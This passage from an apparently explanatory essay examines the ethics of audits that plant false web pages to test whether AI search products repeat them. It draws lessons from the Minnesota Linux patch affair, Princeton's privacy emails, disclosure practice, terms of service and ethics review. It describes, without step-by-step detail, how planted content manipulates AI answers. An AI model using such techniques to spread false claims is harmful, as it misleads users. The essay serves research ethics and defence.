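The dispute resumed in April 2021, when the same group submitted patches from an unrelated project on finding bugs. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, banned the entire university from contributing. Days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper and apologized. They wrote that they should have approached the community's leaders first, and that they didn't want the paper to be a model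 for others.

LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) describes a review by Linux's technical advisory board of all known earlier contributions from the university's paper authors. A reader in the comments counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping. Three flawed patches therefore took up dozens of people's time, even though nobody had accepted them.

The deception also harmed honest colleagues. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out on the project's mailing list that the university had deceived nobody in 2021. As late as April 29, a message from the developers described patches from the university's addresses as submitted in bad faith. Machek asked whether the developers owed the university an apology too.

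The conference set up an ethics committee for its 2022 meeting that can reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university board has approved it. The Linux kernel documentation now includes *Researcher Guidelines*. They allow anyone to study the public code and messages, but require explicit agreement from developers and full disclosure for any experiment on them.

Only some of this applies to audits of AI search. Wu and Lu asked particular people to read and judge their patches, whereas nobody has to review a page on the auditor's own site. But a fake post in a moderated forum does take up a moderator's time, as does a fake paper sent to a preprint server. The committee's point about alternatives applies in full. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have produced equal or better evidence with much less potential for harm, and auditors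 of AI search can often use emulation in the same way.

### The privacy-law emails

Eight months later, a Princeton study ran into trouble even though it planted nothing false in a product. Ross Teixeira and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton and Gunes Acar of Radboud University wanted to know how websites handle people's requests to see the data held about them, a right granted by European and Californian privacy laws.

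In a Princeton University privacy study, researchers posed as consumers and sent questions to websites from domains created for the study, without mentioning Princeton or research. The recipients came from a list of popular websites and from public datasets of companies that track web users, according to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. An automated system found an address for each website and sent the questions. The study's page at Princeton acknowledged that some messages might go to the wrong site or address.

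The wording of the emails caused most of the harm. Goodwin's *The Princeton University Data Access Research* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the emails stated they were not formal data requests but still demanded an answer within the legal time limit. Some recipients feared a lawsuit or regulatory action, and others doubted that the messages were genuine.

On December 17, 2021, Jeff Kosseff, who taught cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, drew attention to the study in a series of tweets. The team had stopped sending emails two days earlier. In a note that Princeton University posted on December 18, Mayer said he had read every message sent to the team and was "dismayed" that the emails had come across as security risks or legal threats. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reported that the team would also write to the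 recipients. In that follow-up email, the team told them to disregard the first one and promised to delete all the responses on December 31 (Princeton Privacy Study, 2021).

The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the study might have done longer-lasting harm by making it harder for ordinary people to use their rights, presumably because companies would now treat real requests with more suspicion.

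The team set out to study websites and overlooked the people who would open the emails. An auditor of AI search can also overlook the people a test affects. Germain's hula-hooping page, for example, named real police departments, whose press officers could have had to answer questions about it.

### Reporting a weakness that has no patch

In coordinated disclosure, a security researcher reports a weakness privately to the company, gives the company an agreed time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes the finding. This works well for a fault in one company's code, because the company can repair the code and the researcher can test the repair.

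A planted-content audit seldom finds a fault that a developer can patch. An AI search product that repeats the only page on a subject is working roughly as intended, and no patch will let it identify which of these pages are false. The developer can add warnings or rank new sites lower, but stricter ranking also hides true pages about obscure subjects.

The company can also block the invented names without fixing the underlying problem. To detect this, the auditor needs to withhold some topics from the report. Suppose the auditor reports ten topics with a marker rate of 30% and withholds ten similar ones with the same rate. If a later test finds 0% on the reported topics and still 30% on the others, the company has probably filtered the names. If both rates fall to 10%, it has probably made a more general change.

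A company that learns the markers during the test can suppress them, so the auditor should report to it after collecting the last answer and before publishing. If the audit finds real danger to users, however, the auditor should stop and report at once.

The AI company may not be the best recipient of a disclosure, because it can stop citing a publishing platform but only the platform can change who gets to post there. Liu and colleagues at Fudan tested how easily a new user could post on 22 publishing platforms linked to sites that AI search often cites, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

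Liu and colleagues sent reports to the companies behind all ten AI systems they tested, covering their methods, findings and some suggested defenses, such as citing a wider range of sites. The companies behind ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi acknowledged receipt and indicated that they would treat the findings as "an important reference for future product optimization". That statement doesn't commit them to any changes, and the paper reports no fixes. The paper also lists no acknowledgment for Grok, DeepSeek, Wenxin or Yuanbao. Its disclosure section doesn't describe any report to the publishing platforms about the underlying weakness.

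Guerra and colleagues in Abu Dhabi made a much narrower report, telling OpenAI about the undocumented log of searches that ChatGPT's web page exposed. OpenAI first classed the report as informational, meaning it didn't consider the exposed log a security vulnerability. After the team sent samples from different dates, OpenAI confirmed that the log had also contained internal settings and model identifiers. OpenAI had removed the most sensitive of these by the time the team submitted the paper, and said it was working on the rest. The paper doesn't mention any report to Google or Perplexity, or any report to OpenAI about the main result, on planted pages.

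Reporting such a log to the company is risky because auditors use it too, even though it could help a manipulator work out how to get a page retrieved. OpenAI kept the search records visible, but another company might respond to the same report by hiding them, which would leave outsiders with no view of the search process.

The most concrete response came from forum moderators who had learned of the problem from the news rather than from a formal report. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech had planted nothing online, but after press coverage of an early draft in June 2026, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that manipulators were already targeting them and changed how they moderated posts. The paper doesn't say what they changed or whether it worked. Because moderators can delete a bad comment the same day, an auditor who finds that AI answers rely heavily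 on particular forums should write to the moderators as well as to the AI companies.

### Terms of service, spam rules and the law

Anyone may put an article on their own website and ask a chatbot about it, so a small audit needs little permission. Larger audits are more likely to conflict with companies' terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid extracting ChatGPT's output automatically, but collecting hundreds of answers by hand is slow and error-prone. The Fudan team used software to operate the systems' ordinary web pages. They kept the pace within normal use and describe their work as consistent with platform policies to the best of their understanding. When companies temporarily limited the Abu Dhabi team's accounts, the researchers slowed down and didn't try to get around the limits. Both teams acted sensibly, but neither says it had the companies' permission.

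Host platforms have their own rules. GitHub, whose free service hosted 36 of the Abu Dhabi pages, bans false content that is likely to harm the public. A page about an invented zone without sensors probably complies, but one about hidden vote manipulation may not.

Google's spam rules forbid "scaled content abuse", producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines write them. A page that Google removes from its index as spam also can't be a source for an AI Overview. Publishing 50,000 pages of invented statistics is plainly mass production, though one article about a hot-dog contest hardly is. Google can penalize a whole site, so an auditor should ask before using an employer's domain.

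Breaking a website's terms is mainly a matter of contract. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorization, and planting a page doesn't involve accessing one, because the crawler retrieves the page. The act also punishes anyone who sends information in order to damage a computer, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data. A prosecutor could try to apply this to planted pages, but that would be a stretch for an ordinary article on an ordinary website.

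Researchers have worried more about fake accounts. Christian Sandvig, whose five types of algorithm audit are now standard, sued the US government over the act with several colleagues. Some of them planned to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination. In 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the act.

In May 2022 the Justice Department went further and told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act over good-faith security research. It defined this as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm to the public, with the results used mainly to improve safety or security. The department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, against their terms, is not by itself enough for a federal charge.

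This gives planted-content audits only limited protection. A company can still sue, because the policy binds only federal prosecutors. It is also unclear whether repeating a false web page counts as a security flaw. The rules of bug bounties, in which companies pay for reports of flaws, suggest that the companies think it doesn't. When OpenAI opened its program in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of ChatGPT's answers. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, likewise directs complaints about content to the product's feedback button.

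AI researchers have proposed safe harbors to fill this gap. In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre at MIT asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith or suspend their accounts. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a template for such a promise. These promises would help auditors when they question an AI system, but much less when they publish pages for it to find, because OpenAI can't give anyone permission to post on Medium or waive the rights of a person whom a planted page defames.

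### Whether an ethics board has to review the audit

US rules require review when a researcher obtains data about a living person by interacting with them or by changing their surroundings for research purposes. In a planted-content audit, the data is about a product, so a board could reasonably decide that it has nothing to review, as Minnesota's did with the Linux patches. Princeton's board also decided that the privacy emails were not human-subjects research.

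Portland State University reached the opposite conclusion in a case that looks more like planting. Peter Boghossian, a philosophy professor there, and two colleagues wrote 20 hoax papers and sent them to academic journals to show that journals in some fields would publish nonsense. Seven had been accepted when the hoax became public in October 2018. The university found that Boghossian had studied human subjects, the journals' editors and reviewers, without the board's approval. In 2019 it barred him from such research until he completed training.

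His defenders replied that reviewing the hoax would have been absurd, because no editor would agree to be fooled. But a board can waive consent for that reason, so it didn't justify skipping review. Their better argument was that the rules exist to protect people from injury, and the editors lost only some time and dignity. A board could have taken that into account, but none was asked.

Whether an audit resembles this case depends on whom the auditor deals with. No one else handles a page on the auditor's own site, whereas the bixonimania papers went to a preprint server that screens submissions. The Fudan team's $14 purchase came closer still, since the researchers gave a vendor a false story to see what it would do. Planting trivial falsehoods about volunteers who have agreed to it is one of the most considerate designs, but it is also among the most likely to need a review because it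 is plainly an experiment on people.

Neither the Fudan paper nor the Abu Dhabi paper mentions an ethics board in its discussion of ethics, so readers can't tell whether one reviewed the work. Each paper could have clarified this in one sentence. Liu and colleagues do say that they designed their study with reference to *The Menlo Report*.

Academics should ask an ethics board before publishing a planted page, even if they expect it to decide that the study doesn't need review. They should describe the page, the host and the likely readers, because a board told only that the study will query a chatbot is likely to let it proceed without close review. The board's decision doesn't settle whether the study is ethical. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards often lack the technical knowledge to see the risk in computer research. It recommends asking whether the work could harm people rather than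 whether it involves human subjects, and a planted page can harm people even if the study has no human subjects.

### Journalists and marketers

Most planted pages come from people who have no ethics board, though the journalists among them have professional codes. The US Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones won't yield information vital to the public. The Editors' Code, which binds most large British newspapers, allows subterfuge only when it is in the public interest and reporters can't get the material by other means.

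These rules fit a reporter who deceives a company better than one who publishes a deceptive article that any reader can find, because the same codes also require reporters to be accurate. A newsroom trying to follow both the deception rules and the accuracy requirement would keep the planted page off its own site, get an editor's approval in advance and reveal the truth as soon as the test ends. Germain's hot-dog article meets most of these conditions, and the ones it misses hardly matter because its subject was so trivial.

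Marketers answer mainly to consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and a specific rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024. Britain has banned fake reviews since April 2025. A made-up paperweight company that sells nothing probably breaks neither country's rules, because consumers can't lose money on it. Marketers also don't have to get the design approved, tell the AI company or correct the record afterwards.

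Marketers also have the strongest interest in the result. An agency that sells AI visibility gains customers by showing that AI answers are easy to influence, so its report is partly an advertisement. Journalists and academics want striking results too, but they don't usually sell the technique. Since no law fills the gap, an agency could at least list the affected groups and expected harms before it starts, and show the plan to someone outside the company.

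### How much of the method to publish

Other researchers can't check an audit without knowing its methods, but the same details can help people who want to plant lies for profit. The university teams made different choices about what to release. Guerra and colleagues released their code and all their planted pages, and their paper includes the instructions they used to generate the pages. Liu and colleagues are withholding their templates for writing posts and any other tools that would make misuse easier, but may release summary data after a review.

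The Fudan team gives three reasons for publishing: vendors already sell this service, defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and without evidence nobody can judge how serious the problem is. Zhang and colleagues add that the weakness is built into the design of these systems. In their tests, blocking sites that anyone can edit stopped the manipulation but also removed useful sources.

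The claim that manipulators already know is the weakest of these arguments. They know that planting works, but not necessarily which sites each product favors or how long it takes. Publishing such measurements saves them some research. *The Menlo Report* also warns that people with bad intentions may exploit a new weakness before anyone can repair it. With AI search, they could have a very long time to do so, since no repair is scheduled.

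But secrecy hasn't protected anyone so far. The vendor that the Fudan researchers hired didn't need their paper to do its work. And others found the problems described earlier, such as success rates that depend on the host or the starting day, only because the teams published enough detail to recalculate the results.

Readers can check an audit mostly without the details that would help a manipulator. To check a marker rate, they need the questions, dates, scoring rules, results for every topic and saved answers, but not the program that writes convincing false pages. An auditor can publish those details and give the program to other researchers on request. The ranking of hosts is more difficult because it would help both readers and manipulators. The auditor can publish how much the results varied between hosts, and send the hosts' names to the AI companies and the platforms first.
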